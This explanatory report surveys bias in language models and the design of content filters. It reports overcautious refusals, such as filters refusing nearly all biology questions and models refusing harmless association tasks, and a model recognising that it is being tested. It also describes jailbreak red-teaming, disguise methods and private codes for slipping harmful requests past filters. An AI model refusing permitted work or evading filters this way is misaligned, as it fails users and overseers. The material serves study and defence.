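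Annotators would struggle to notice dialect prejudice because they compare answers to the same prompt, and the prejudice shows only in a comparison of answers to prompts in different dialects. Someone who reads a guilty verdict can't tell whether the model would have acquitted the same defendant if they had spoken standard English. Even a reviewer who looked for the difference would need about 800 verdicts in each dialect to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between conviction rates of 68.7% and 62.1% at the usual 5% significance level. If nobody penalises the biased answers, they get the same reward as fair ones, so training doesn't change the odds of the model giving one rather than the other.

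On this account, supplying the missing examples should help. Kondapally and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B to rate each AAE tweet as it had rated the standard English version. The gap between the ratings narrowed for about half of the traits but widened for others, and the results were less consistent when the model rated both versions together. They trained on only about 1,600 pairs of tweets, so a larger and more varied set might work better. But the results don't suggest that the problem would disappear as soon as annotators noticed it.

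Reward models could also make matters worse by preferring standard English. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on prompts and answers machine-translated into AAE. All 17 were worse at predicting which answer people preferred on the translations, by an average of 4 percentage points, and gave the translated answers lower scores than the standard English ones.

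Awkward translations may explain some of this penalty. AAE speakers who checked the output of one of the translation tools rated its naturalness at about 3 out of 5. When Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six of the reward models preferred standard English, nine preferred AAE, and two showed no significant difference. The researchers had to score these texts without a prompt, which may have affected the results.

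Yang found no uniform penalty in ten other reward models either. On average they favoured standard English in questions about algorithms and AAE in questions about logic and planning, but all the effects were small. One 8-billion-parameter model reversed its overall preference after instruction tuning. Even a reward model that preferred answers in standard English would mainly teach a language model to write that way, and would not necessarily teach it that AAE speakers are lazy. The evidence better supports Yang's more modest point that reward models give no consistent signal that could correct a bias from the original training text.

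### When a model does not register race

If annotators merely overlooked covert stereotypes, training should leave those stereotypes about as strong as before. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found a case in which they became much stronger. The paper compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with the version Meta had trained to be helpful and safe. Both versions come from the same original training, so the comparison is cleaner than the one between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, although it covers all of Meta's post-training, not only human feedback.

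The researchers wrote 9,232 prompts in two closely matched forms. The overt prompts asked the model whether it agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". The covert prompts asked the model to pair the words itself. Post-training reduced biased answers to the overt prompts from 49.6% to 8.1%. On the covert prompts, post-training raised the share of negative words, guilty phrases and weapons that the model paired with "black" from 64.1% to 91.4%, compared with the 50% expected from random pairing.

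Sun and colleagues suspected that the model's safeguards respond to race, and that the trained model was treating "black" and "white" as colours. They tested this on the smaller Llama 3 8B with activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another. They recorded the activity at "black" and "white" in the word-pairing prompts, then inserted it into a new prompt that asked the model whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. Their score is the resulting rise in the probability of "color" minus the rise in the probability of "race", so a positive score means the model leans towards colour.

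The score was −0.02 for the base model and 0.19 for the trained one. The trained model also scored 0.19 when the prompt stated that the words were colours, so it treated the ambiguous words much like colours. When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake, its score was −0.35, so it could represent race when the context was clear. Names also reversed the bias in the 70B model, which chose the Black names for only 38.5% of the negative words.

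The researchers reduced the bias by making the model more likely to treat "black" and "white" as racial terms. When they copied the 8B model's internal activity for the phrase "Race: black and white" into the word-pairing prompts, its biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples in which a question used "black" and "white" ambiguously and the answer treated them as racial terms reduced biased pairings to about 42%. Fine-tuning only the first 20 of its 32 layers was enough to reach that level, while fine-tuning only the last 12 left the figure at 58.7%.

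Fine-tuning the early layers also reduced overt bias from 61.1% to 11.5%, but the model failed to give a definite answer to 3.7% of questions, up from 0.7%. When the researchers changed all the layers, that figure rose to 16.8%.

These results are hard to interpret as prejudice against people. If the trained model processes "black" as a colour, its pairings may come from phrases such as "black mood" or from the symbolism of light and dark. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased if someone could plausibly take it as racial. That is a reasonable standard for a product, but the much lower figure for names suggests that 91.4% greatly overstates any bias against Black people.

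It is also unclear whether the explanation extends to dialect. Yang trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of nine models, and it identified a question's dialect with at least 99% accuracy. The models therefore encoded the dialect, although they may not have connected it with race or with anything their safety training covered. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) offer some evidence for such a gap. They had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 complete sentences from Wikipedia for different kinds of users. The models refused more often when a user claimed to be Black, but not when the request was in AAE. The dialect prompts were artificial, but we would expect this pattern if safeguards are triggered by the name of a group.

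### Whether reasoning helps

Reasoning before an answer gives a model a chance to detect a stereotype. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) ran the word-association test by Bai and colleagues with and without reasoning, using 15 stereotypes and repeating each test 50 times.

| | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
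|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The first two reductions are large, and the other two are not statistically significant. The OpenAI row compares two different models, so something other than reasoning may explain part of the change. For Claude and Gemini, the researchers could switch reasoning on and off in the same model.

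Across all the models, reasoning helped most with the stereotype that links Black people with guilt. It made almost no difference for skin tone or body weight. This fits the idea that a model must first recognise a social topic, since words such as "dark" and "thin" have many everyday meanings unrelated to people.

Apsel and Jones also tested neutral words that often appear in positive or negative contexts. "Cause", for example, tends to precede something bad, and "restore" something good. The models associated such words with pleasant or unpleasant ones, and reasoning did not weaken these associations, so it doesn't suppress everything a model has learned from patterns in text. The researchers think reasoning may let some models apply the values they learned in training, but the researchers can't confirm this without access to the models' internals.

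In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) compared how much reasoning models use to follow rules that match stereotypes and rules that go against them. For example, they told a model to sort men's names under "career" and women's names under "family", then gave it a name such as Steve. In the other condition, they reversed the rule. Both rules are equally simple, but o3-mini used 53% more reasoning tokens on average when the rule went against the usual association. DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B showed the same tendency in most of the ten tests.

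Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the opposite on race and gender, using more tokens when the rule followed the stereotype. It refused 21% of the tasks, and 84% of those refusals came when the rule followed the stereotype. o3-mini refused only 6%, but 85% of its refusals came when the rule contradicted the stereotype, for example by pairing Black names with pleasant words, a task where refusing protects nobody.

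The extra reasoning shows that learned associations can still affect a model's work when its final answers follow the instructions. It does not prove hostility towards any group, because all five models also used more tokens when they had to put insects with pleasant words and flowers with unpleasant ones. Claude often recognised the test, and about 16% of its reasoning mentioned the IAT by name. If the newer Claude model that Apsel and Jones tested did the same, its lower scores may not carry over to tasks that don't look like a test.

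### Do association tests predict decisions?

Psychologists have long disagreed about what the IAT measures in people. Some think it measures unconscious prejudice, while others, as Apsel and Jones explain, think it reflects which words and ideas often occur together in a person's surroundings. The second reading suits language models well, since they learn from such patterns. A model harms nobody by writing "girl" after "literature", so the test matters only if the same associations affect how the model treats people.

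Bai and colleagues therefore had the eight models make decisions. A model first wrote short profiles of two people, such as a Black and a White job candidate, and then recommended one for an executive position and the other for a secretarial one. Over many tasks, an unbiased model would make the stereotypical choice half of the time. The models made it significantly more often for 19 of the 21 stereotypes. GPT-4 tended to recommend the White candidate for the executive job, and models generally chose men to lead workshops about careers. The models declined to answer in about 20% of the tests.

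The word-association scores predicted these decisions better than an older method that measures how close words are in a model's internal representations, but still only loosely. Bias in the decisions was weaker and more variable than in the word test. Larger models had higher association scores but did not make more biased decisions. So a developer could not use the word test alone to rank models by how fairly they would treat applicants.

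The decisions were artificial too. Bai and colleagues designed theirs around known stereotypes and made the model give the better role to one of two people. Hofmann and colleagues' invented trials are even further from practice, since no court would convict someone on the evidence of one tweet. These experiments show that covert associations can change a decision when there is little else to base it on, but not how often this happens when a model has a full CV or a case file.

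In these studies, the form of the question affected how much bias the models showed. GPT-4 treated different groups almost equally when Bai and colleagues gave it an existing set of 70 yes-or-no decisions, but it was biased when it had to choose between two people. Similarly, the models tested by Kondapally and colleagues were more biased when they were given both dialects together. A company could therefore test its hiring software on one application at a time, find no bias, and then use it to rank applicants, with some groups regularly ending up lower.

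## What can a content filter catch, and at what cost?

A content filter usually reads one exchange at a time, so it would miss hiring software that keeps ranking some groups lower. It is much better suited to rare bad answers, because it only has to detect one when it appears, while RLHF has to make the answer unlikely in advance and testers have to find it among billions of others. If a model gives a forbidden answer once in 100,000 replies and a filter catches 95% of such answers, users will see one about once in 2 million replies. This assumes that the filter works as well on those answers as on the ones its developers tested, and that someone thought to forbid them.

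### From word lists to classifiers

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words. It is fast, and anyone can check that it works as intended, because a text either contains a listed word or doesn't. But single words are a poor guide to harm. A filter that blocks every prompt containing "kill" will block a question about how to kill a frozen program and pass a threat that avoids the word. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on Astroware AI's open-weights filter, points out that the vocabulary of weapons, fraud and self-harm also appears in journalism, legal analysis, historical research and support for victims.

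Most current filters are classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to score how likely a text is to be harmful. Since Llama Guard appeared in 2023, many of them have been language models trained to judge prompts or answers against a written list of risks. A classifier can still rely on suspicious words if most of its harmful examples contain them and most of its harmless ones don't. HaloGuard's developers tried to prevent this. For every kind of harmful request in their training data, they generated harmless requests on the same topic, with similar vocabulary but a different purpose.

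Across seven public tests, the smaller of the developers' two filters wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. It has 0.8 billion parameters and did better overall than open filters with up to 27 billion. The developers reviewed the remaining errors and concluded that most of the apparent misses were mistakes in the tests' labels, so people don't always agree on what a filter should catch.

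HaloGuard reads only prompts. A prompt filter can act before the model has written anything, but it has to predict from the request what the answer would contain. A filter on answers can read the answer itself, but chatbots display their answers as they write them, so the filter must assess unfinished text. The answer classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), built at Anthropic, estimates after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer as soon as the estimate passes a set level, but it can't take back what the user has already read.

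Training a classifier to do this is difficult because each example has one label for the whole exchange. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would push the paragraph's score towards 50%, since half the examples containing it are labelled "harmful". Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, solve this by giving the most weight to the points in a text where the classifier is most confident of harm, so training barely penalises the classifier for scoring a harmless opening as harmless. They also average the scores of neighbouring tokens so that a single suspicious word can't stop an answer.

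### Choosing a threshold

A classifier scores each exchange, and the developer sets the score at which the filter blocks it. A lower threshold catches more harmful exchanges but also blocks more harmless ones. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) uses the term "safety margin" for the band of probably harmless requests that the company blocks on purpose. With a wide margin, only requests that look very clearly safe get through.

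Because harmful conversations are rare, most of the conversations that even an accurate filter blocks are harmless. If 100 of 1 million conversations are harmful, a filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest will block 95 harmful conversations and about 5,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 2% of the conversations it blocks are harmful.

Moving the threshold changes these numbers substantially. The table shows the effect for the same filter, assuming that the scores of harmful and harmless conversations form two bell curves of equal width.

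| Harmful conversations caught | Harmless conversations blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 360 | 18% |
| 95% | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 99% | 29,000 | 0.3% |
| 99.9% | 129,000 | 0.08% |

Raising the filter's catch rate from 95% to 99% stops four more harmful conversations but also blocks 24,000 more harmless ones, because the last few harmful conversations look the most like ordinary ones.

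Whether 5,000 wrong blocks are too many depends on what the correct ones prevent. At the 95% setting, the filter blocks about 53 harmless conversations for each harmful one. That is worth doing to stop someone from getting help with building a weapon, but clearly not to prevent a rude joke. The consequences for blocked users matter too. Someone whose question goes to a weaker model loses less than someone who gets no answer, while a company that banned every blocked user would ban about 5,000 innocent people along with at most 95 others. Wrong blocks also affect some users more than others, since a toxicologist will trigger a filter for poisons far more often than an accountant will.

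### The Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, first described in early 2025, are the best-documented filters in commercial use. They are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards that work on the great majority of forbidden questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because making a chemical or biological weapon takes many steps. Someone without training would need reliable, detailed help with nearly every step and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one.

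The classifiers get their name from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. In the list for chemical weapons, the permitted topics include common medications and high-school chemistry, and the forbidden ones include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. Without the permitted topics, the classifiers would block far too much. The researchers had a language model that had not been trained to be harmless write prompts and answers for every topic. They made more examples by translating and rewording these and by imitating known jailbreaks, added harmless texts from contractors, and trained the classifiers on the result. If the rules change, developers can generate new examples and train again.

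To test a prototype filter, Anthropic invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. They submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. No participant got answers to more than six questions in similar detail, even across all their reports. Many of the highest scores were due to weaknesses in the automatic grader. One apparent success was due to a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

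The prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A filter that refuses so much ought to be hard to get past, so this exercise could not show that a usable filter would be hard to get past too.

The next version had a list limited to chemical weapons, many more permitted topics and a smaller underlying model. The classifiers reduced the success rate of a large set of machine-generated jailbreaks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. They added 23.7% to the cost of computing answers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's post about the research, describes this increase as not statistically significant. Sharma and colleagues add that it was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

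In February 2025 Anthropic put a system of this kind online for a week so that people, who are more inventive than a jailbreak generator, could try to break it. The company counted 339 participants who got past at least one of eight questions, and estimated that they spent 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants had by the end, one of them with a universal jailbreak. But an automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone planning to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and fixed the weakness.

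A filter that some people can get past may still protect against plans with many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on the most successful participant in the first exercise. The attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting one at every step of a ten-step process is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. In the model, the steps are independent and equally hard. An attacker with a universal jailbreak would do much better, because whatever worked at one step would probably work at the next.

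### A cheaper successor

The main problem with the 2025 classifiers was how much compute they used. The successor that Cunningham and colleagues published in January 2026 uses a check that needs very little compute for all traffic and a more demanding one only for traffic that looks suspicious.

The first check is a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations the model already computes as it writes. For a model the size of Google's Gemma 3 27B, the researchers estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate classifier, with 4 billion parameters, takes about 8 billion. When the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier reads the prompt and answer together, since some answers look harmless without the question. The system then combines the two scores, which works well because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

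Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the first stage to an employee who can pass a difficult case to a manager instead of turning the customer away. The base-rate example shows why this helps. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. At that rate, 55,000 of the million conversations in the example would be sent on. If these included nearly all of the 100 harmful ones, about 1 in 550 conversations reaching the second stage would be harmful, compared with 1 in 10,000 overall. The second stage could block one in every 110 conversations it received, and the system would still block only 0.05% of the total.

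The system flagged real traffic at that rate. The researchers compared the system with an updated version of the earlier design and two intermediate designs.

| Design | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
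| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic says the final system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

The improvement in security is less certain. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one serious weakness, meaning a method that got substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. At the rate for the earlier design, they would have expected to find 3.7, but would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. No one found a universal jailbreak for the final system. The paid testers didn't find one for the two-stage design without a probe either, but experts outside that programme broke that design with considerable effort and automated tools. A good result in such an exercise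 therefore depends partly on who took part.

Anthropic also reports that the final system refused 87% fewer harmless requests than the original, 0.05% compared with 0.38%, though the 0.38% came from a small sample. The reduction is about 32% relative to the updated version of the earlier design in the table, and both intermediate designs refused slightly fewer harmless requests than the final one.

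### Why narrow topics suit filters

These low rates depend on the subject. According to Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, a help page for businesses, the filters on that model look only for a narrow category of content related to weapons of mass destruction, and they still block some legitimate requests. This subject suits a filter because few people have an innocent reason to ask how to purify a restricted chemical in quantity, and the developer can specify fairly exactly what to forbid. The danger also lies in the text itself, and a miss could do so much harm that many wrong blocks are worth accepting. Even a modest widening of the topic increases wrong blocks. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to the longer list, which covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones, the rate of wrong blocks on real traffic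 was about 1.74%.

Claude Fable 5's filters covered a much broader topic. At launch, they sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model, because Anthropic's tests suggested that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they could not find elsewhere. The filters acted in fewer than 5% of sessions. Even a rate of 1% would be 20 times the narrow filter's 0.05%, though the narrow filter's figure counts requests rather than sessions.

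The average understated the filter's effect on people working in the affected fields. The testing firm Vals AI found that the model refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. In tests by Artificial Analysis, the weaker model took over on about 8% of tasks, most of them scientific. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, mentions a user who joked that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made", and others whose sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

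In August Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules to describe harmless uses in much more detail, then retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's tests. The new rules helped most with questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork, which the cruder filter had wrongly flagged as dangerous. The company had expected the frustration but defends its original decision, saying a more precise filter would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

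Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, and better rules may not be enough in these fields. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, researchers isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. As with the caretaker's question about cleaning products, the filter can't check who is asking, and a request from a vaccine or drug laboratory may be identical to one from a poisoner.

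Computer security has the same problem. In a post about Fable 5's filters, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. "Dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders. Breaking into a system can be a crime or a routine security test, depending on who does it and whether the owner has agreed. Anthropic intends to block such requests until it can identify legitimate users more reliably. It is taking a similar approach in biology, where professionals who pass verification can use several of its models with more permissive filters.

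Tightening a filter in a field like cybersecurity can do more harm than good. After researchers at Amazon reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks that method in over 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupts more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Yet when Anthropic checked the report, it found that many less capable models could identify the same software flaws, so the method gave attackers little they couldn't already get elsewhere.

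Many of the undesigned habits described earlier are even harder to filter than biology. A developer could easily block the word "goblin", and OpenAI's instruction to Codex had much the same purpose. Flattery has no comparable word to block. Whether "This is a brilliant plan" is sycophantic or accurate depends on how good the plan is, so the filter would have to judge the plan. If it could do that reliably, the developer would do better to use it in training.

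### Telling the filter's work from the model's

When a filtered chatbot refuses a request, the user often can't tell whether the filter blocked it or the model declined because of its training. Published tests usually report the combined total and credit it to the filter. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (August 2026) separated the two in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. They counted the filter's blocks by searching for the fixed message it sends in place of the model's answer when it blocks a prompt, then used a language model to identify refusals among the remaining answers.

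In one test, the same text filter, WildGuard, screened requests to two open models, with 100 harmful requests in each condition. When the requests were disguised, as an attacker's might be, the filter blocked 28 to 30 and the models refused another 34 to 44. The filter therefore accounted for 41% to 45% of the requests stopped. When the harmful request was in a part of the input that the filter doesn't read, its share was 0%.

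In another condition, the researchers gave the filter the plain request behind each disguise. It blocked 98 of 100, and its share rose to 99%. No filter gets this help in real use, but some published tests provide it, often by accident. Zhang and colleagues checked several widely used testing programs and found that they store only one version of each request, so they can't distinguish what the attacker sent from what the attacker wanted. The effect on published results can be large. One safeguard had seemed to cut successful attacks by 63 percentage points, but when it was given only what an attacker would send, the reduction was 3 points, which was not statistically significant.

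The researchers stress that a filter's share of the refusals is not a measure of the harm it prevents. The filter acts first, so it is credited with stopping requests that the model would have refused anyway. In a test with 100 undisguised requests, WildGuard blocked them all, but Qwen3-VL-8B had given harmful answers to only three without a filter. Pixtral 12B was much more willing to answer. When the harmful request was outside the text, it gave harmful answers 60% of the time without a filter, 59% and 61% with two text-only filters, and 2% with a filter that could read the whole input. How much a filter adds therefore depends on the model as well as the filter.

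To find out what a filter adds, a developer has to run the same prompts with and without it. Sharma and colleagues did this with a sample of prompts from their first exercise. Claude gave harmful answers to about 16% of them without safety training and about 14% with it. Adding the prompt classifier lowered the figure to 2%, and adding the answer classifier as well brought it to 0.5%. The filters accounted for most of the reduction. But people had written these prompts specifically to defeat a model's safeguards, so the small effect of safety training here is weak evidence of how it handles ordinary requests.

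### What theory rules out

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that filters have limits engineering cannot remove, because a filter cannot in general verify what an output means. They call for new approaches to what they term censorship.

Glukhov and colleagues base part of their case on Rice's theorem, a classic result in computer science that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless the property is trivial. Language models write programs, so no filter can identify every harmful program and pass every harmless one. The theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not technically apply to real ones. They note, though, that working out what an unfamiliar program will do is hard in practice too.

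Glukhov and colleagues also make an argument that does apply to texts of limited length. What a text means depends on what its reader knows, so if a user and a model share a private code, a harmless-looking text can stand for a forbidden one. A filter that doesn't know the code can't rule this out for any text, so it would have to block everything to be certain of stopping forbidden content. The proof assumes that the model can apply any code the user specifies without mistakes and that the user can reverse it. Glukhov and colleagues concede that existing models may not be able to do this, but they expect the risk to grow as models improve.

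Cunningham and colleagues have since measured how much accuracy a model can lose when an attacker disguises requests and answers to get them past a filter. On a test of advanced science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 32.3% and 49% under two methods of disguise. An attacker who relied on such methods would get much worse advice, at least from that model. The researchers worry about the gap between the two results because it suggests that someone could find a method that reduces accuracy less.

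Even a filter that understood every text perfectly could let through harmless pieces that add up to a harmful whole. Someone could obtain the pieces in separate conversations, and the filter would be right to pass each one. This requires knowing which pieces to ask for and how to combine them, so it helps experts more than the untrained people whom Anthropic's filters are mainly meant to stop. Monitoring across conversations can reveal some of these attempts. Glukhov and colleagues would prefer rules that a program can check with certainty, such as a requirement that text match a permitted pattern, together with the access controls that computer security already uses. Such rules are as dependable as a word list, but limiting a model to approved patterns makes it much less useful.

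*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to prove that no efficient external filter can exist for some models. The main theorem assumes that some messages can't be read without a certain amount of computation, which cryptographers widely believe but have not proved. If a model has time for that computation and its prompt filter does not, the filter can't distinguish a prompt with a harmful request hidden in such a message from an innocent one.

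The theorem assumes that the filter is significantly faster than the model. Ball and colleagues consider this realistic because a developer with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could use the filter instead. A separate theorem about filters on answers does not require this assumption. It shows that for any model there could be another of similar speed whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's answers, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. Here "harmful" is defined by a standard the filter has no access to, as when the damage from a complicated business plan becomes clear only after someone carries it out.

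Both theorems show that such models can exist, not that Claude or ChatGPT is one. The researchers accept that the models in their proofs behave in contrived ways, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones. They cite a 2016 attack in which someone stole more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network by using a flaw once regarded as a theoretical curiosity.

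These results mean that a developer can't prove that an external filter will stop every harmful exchange with every possible model, and should not promise it. But the 2025 classifiers still reduced successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, and antivirus software has been useful for decades even though Rice's theorem also applies to it. The proofs also assume an opponent who is trying to deceive the filter, but when a student unexpectedly receives a dangerous answer, the student hasn't hidden anything, and usually the model hasn't either.

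The theorem about prompt filters also applies only to filters that have no access to the model's internals. The probe in Anthropic's newer system reads the model's activations while it writes, and by then a model that can uncover a hidden request may already have done so. No theorem guarantees that the probe would then recognise the request, so this has to be tested by experiment.

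## Why do stereotypes pass through filters?

A stereotype can pass through a filter undisguised because the filter judges each story separately. If a model makes the secretary a woman in 95 of every 100 stories, the stories together convey a stereotype, even though the filter is right to pass each one.

A more accurate classifier would not help, because a single story doesn't contain enough information to show that a model is skewed. Compare this model, which makes 95% of its secretaries women, with one that makes half of them women. One story about a female secretary is 1.9 times as likely to come from the skewed model (0.95 / 0.5), which is weak evidence. Ten such stories in a row are about 600 times as likely to come from it (1.9¹⁰), but a filter that judges each exchange separately can't combine that evidence.

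Even a developer who knew about the pattern could not sensibly correct it with a filter, because a filter can only remove answers. To turn 95 women and 5 men into equal numbers, it would have to block 90 of the stories about women, leaving 90% of users without a story. Any additional stories about male secretaries have to come from the model.

Filters are more useful against overt prejudice, such as a sentence claiming that women are unfit to manage people. But RLHF already discourages such sentences, and much of the remaining stereotyping is in how often the model puts each group in a given role across many outputs.

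### Counting characters in 650,000 stories

In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) looked for such proportions in fiction. Each prompt gave the main character one characteristic, such as a religion or an income level, and one situation, such as going to a job interview. The model had to invent everything else. Pairing 79 characteristics with 36 situations gave 2,844 prompts, which native speakers helped to prepare in ten languages. Each of 23 recent models wrote a story of about 200 words for every prompt in every language, about 650,000 stories in total. Three language models then extracted whatever each story revealed about 19 attributes of the character, such as age, job and education.

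The researchers used Fisher's exact test to find out which characteristics went together more often than chance would explain. They applied it first to whole attributes, such as religion and profession, and then to specific pairs, such as "Jewish" and "finance". Because they tested so many pairs, they made the criterion stricter to limit false alarms. A pair a, b also needed a lift of at least 2, where

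Lift(a, b) = P(b | a) / P(b).

If 5% of all characters work in finance but 15% of the Jewish characters do, the lift is 3.

The threshold excludes trivial differences but can also exclude large ones. Lift can't exceed 1 / P(b), so if 60% of a model's characters are women, the lift from "secretary" to "woman" is at most 1.67, even if every secretary is a woman. *StereoTales* found a link from administrative jobs to women in all ten languages, but only models in which women made up no more than half of the characters could have met the threshold.

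An association with a lift of 2 can be harmless, as when old people in stories are disproportionately retired. The researchers therefore asked 247 people in the UK whether the 1,580 associations reinforced harmful stereotypes. Each person rated 50 associations from 1 to 5, so each association received about eight ratings. The researchers counted an association as harmful if its median rating was 4 or higher.

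By this standard, every model produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, along with about 200 harmless ones each. All 23 models linked non-binary characters with the arts and creative industries. Twelve linked Jewish characters with financial professions, ten linked high incomes with being Jewish, and three linked women with administrative jobs. Many of the harmful associations appeared in models from several companies. The paper gives the share that appeared in at least half of the models as 25% in one place and 20% in another.

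The researchers detected no difference in harmful associations between larger and smaller models, though models that rank higher on a public leaderboard tended to produce slightly more of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral models produced somewhat fewer than Google and Alibaba models, but the difference was not statistically conclusive.

Models look much less biased on older tests. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.7% on BBQ, where GPT-4 had already looked almost free of bias. A model can avoid stereotypes on that test by answering "not enough info", but when it writes a story about a Jewish man on his way to a job interview, it has to choose a job for him to apply for. The *StereoTales* prompts also named the group openly, unlike the dialect experiments by Hofmann and colleagues. Naming a group may therefore stop a model from stating a stereotype but not from writing stories that fit one.

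The language of the prompt strongly affected which stereotypes appeared. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in only one or two languages. In English, models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as poorly educated. Models linked rural life with illiteracy almost exclusively in languages connected with developing countries, but they linked poverty with disability in all ten languages. Models generally produced fewer harmful associations about the majority groups among a language's speakers and more about protected minorities.

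Christians were an exception. Models produced more harmful associations about them in the seven languages where Christians are the majority. Le Jeune and colleagues suspect that models link the word "Christian" to other characteristics, such as, in English, those of working-class Latin American immigrants. Their method counts pairs of characteristics and can't determine which one is responsible. The results do show that a developer who tests only in English will miss many of the stereotypes that users of other languages get.

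The 23 models also rated the associations for harm, and their average ratings correlated at 0.62 with people's, where 1 would be a perfect match in ranking. The models rated gender stereotypes as more harmful than people did, but underrated those about religion, immigration, education, employment and income. The last three were also among the attributes with the most harmful associations. So a developer who asked a model to check its own associations would get the least reliable judgements on some of the subjects that most need checking.

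When the prompt forbade stereotypical depictions, models produced fewer associations overall and fewer harmful ones. Encouraging diverse and inclusive characters gave about the same results as no instruction at all. A business could easily add the prohibition to its system prompt, though it would still have to check the effect on its own users' requests.

Six of the seven authors work for Giskard, which sells AI testing and so has a commercial interest in showing that standard tests miss problems. They have published the stories, code and ratings so others can check the work. All the raters lived in the UK and about 90% were White, so they may have overlooked stereotypes that readers in India or Ukraine would recognise. The researchers therefore regard their counts as lower bounds.

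### Being alone with a Briton or an Algerian

Stereotypes of this kind also appear in everyday products. In August 2026, users noticed that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that its Gemini model writes above search results, responded very differently to "I'm alone with a …" depending on the nationality that followed. For a Briton, the summary suggested making tea. *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups* (Tangermann and Christian, 2026) reports that the summary for "I'm alone with an African" advised anyone in danger to lock the door, move somewhere safe and call the emergency services. In *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query* (2026), the search researcher Mitra found that a warning also appeared for "muslim", but not for "christian" or "hindu".

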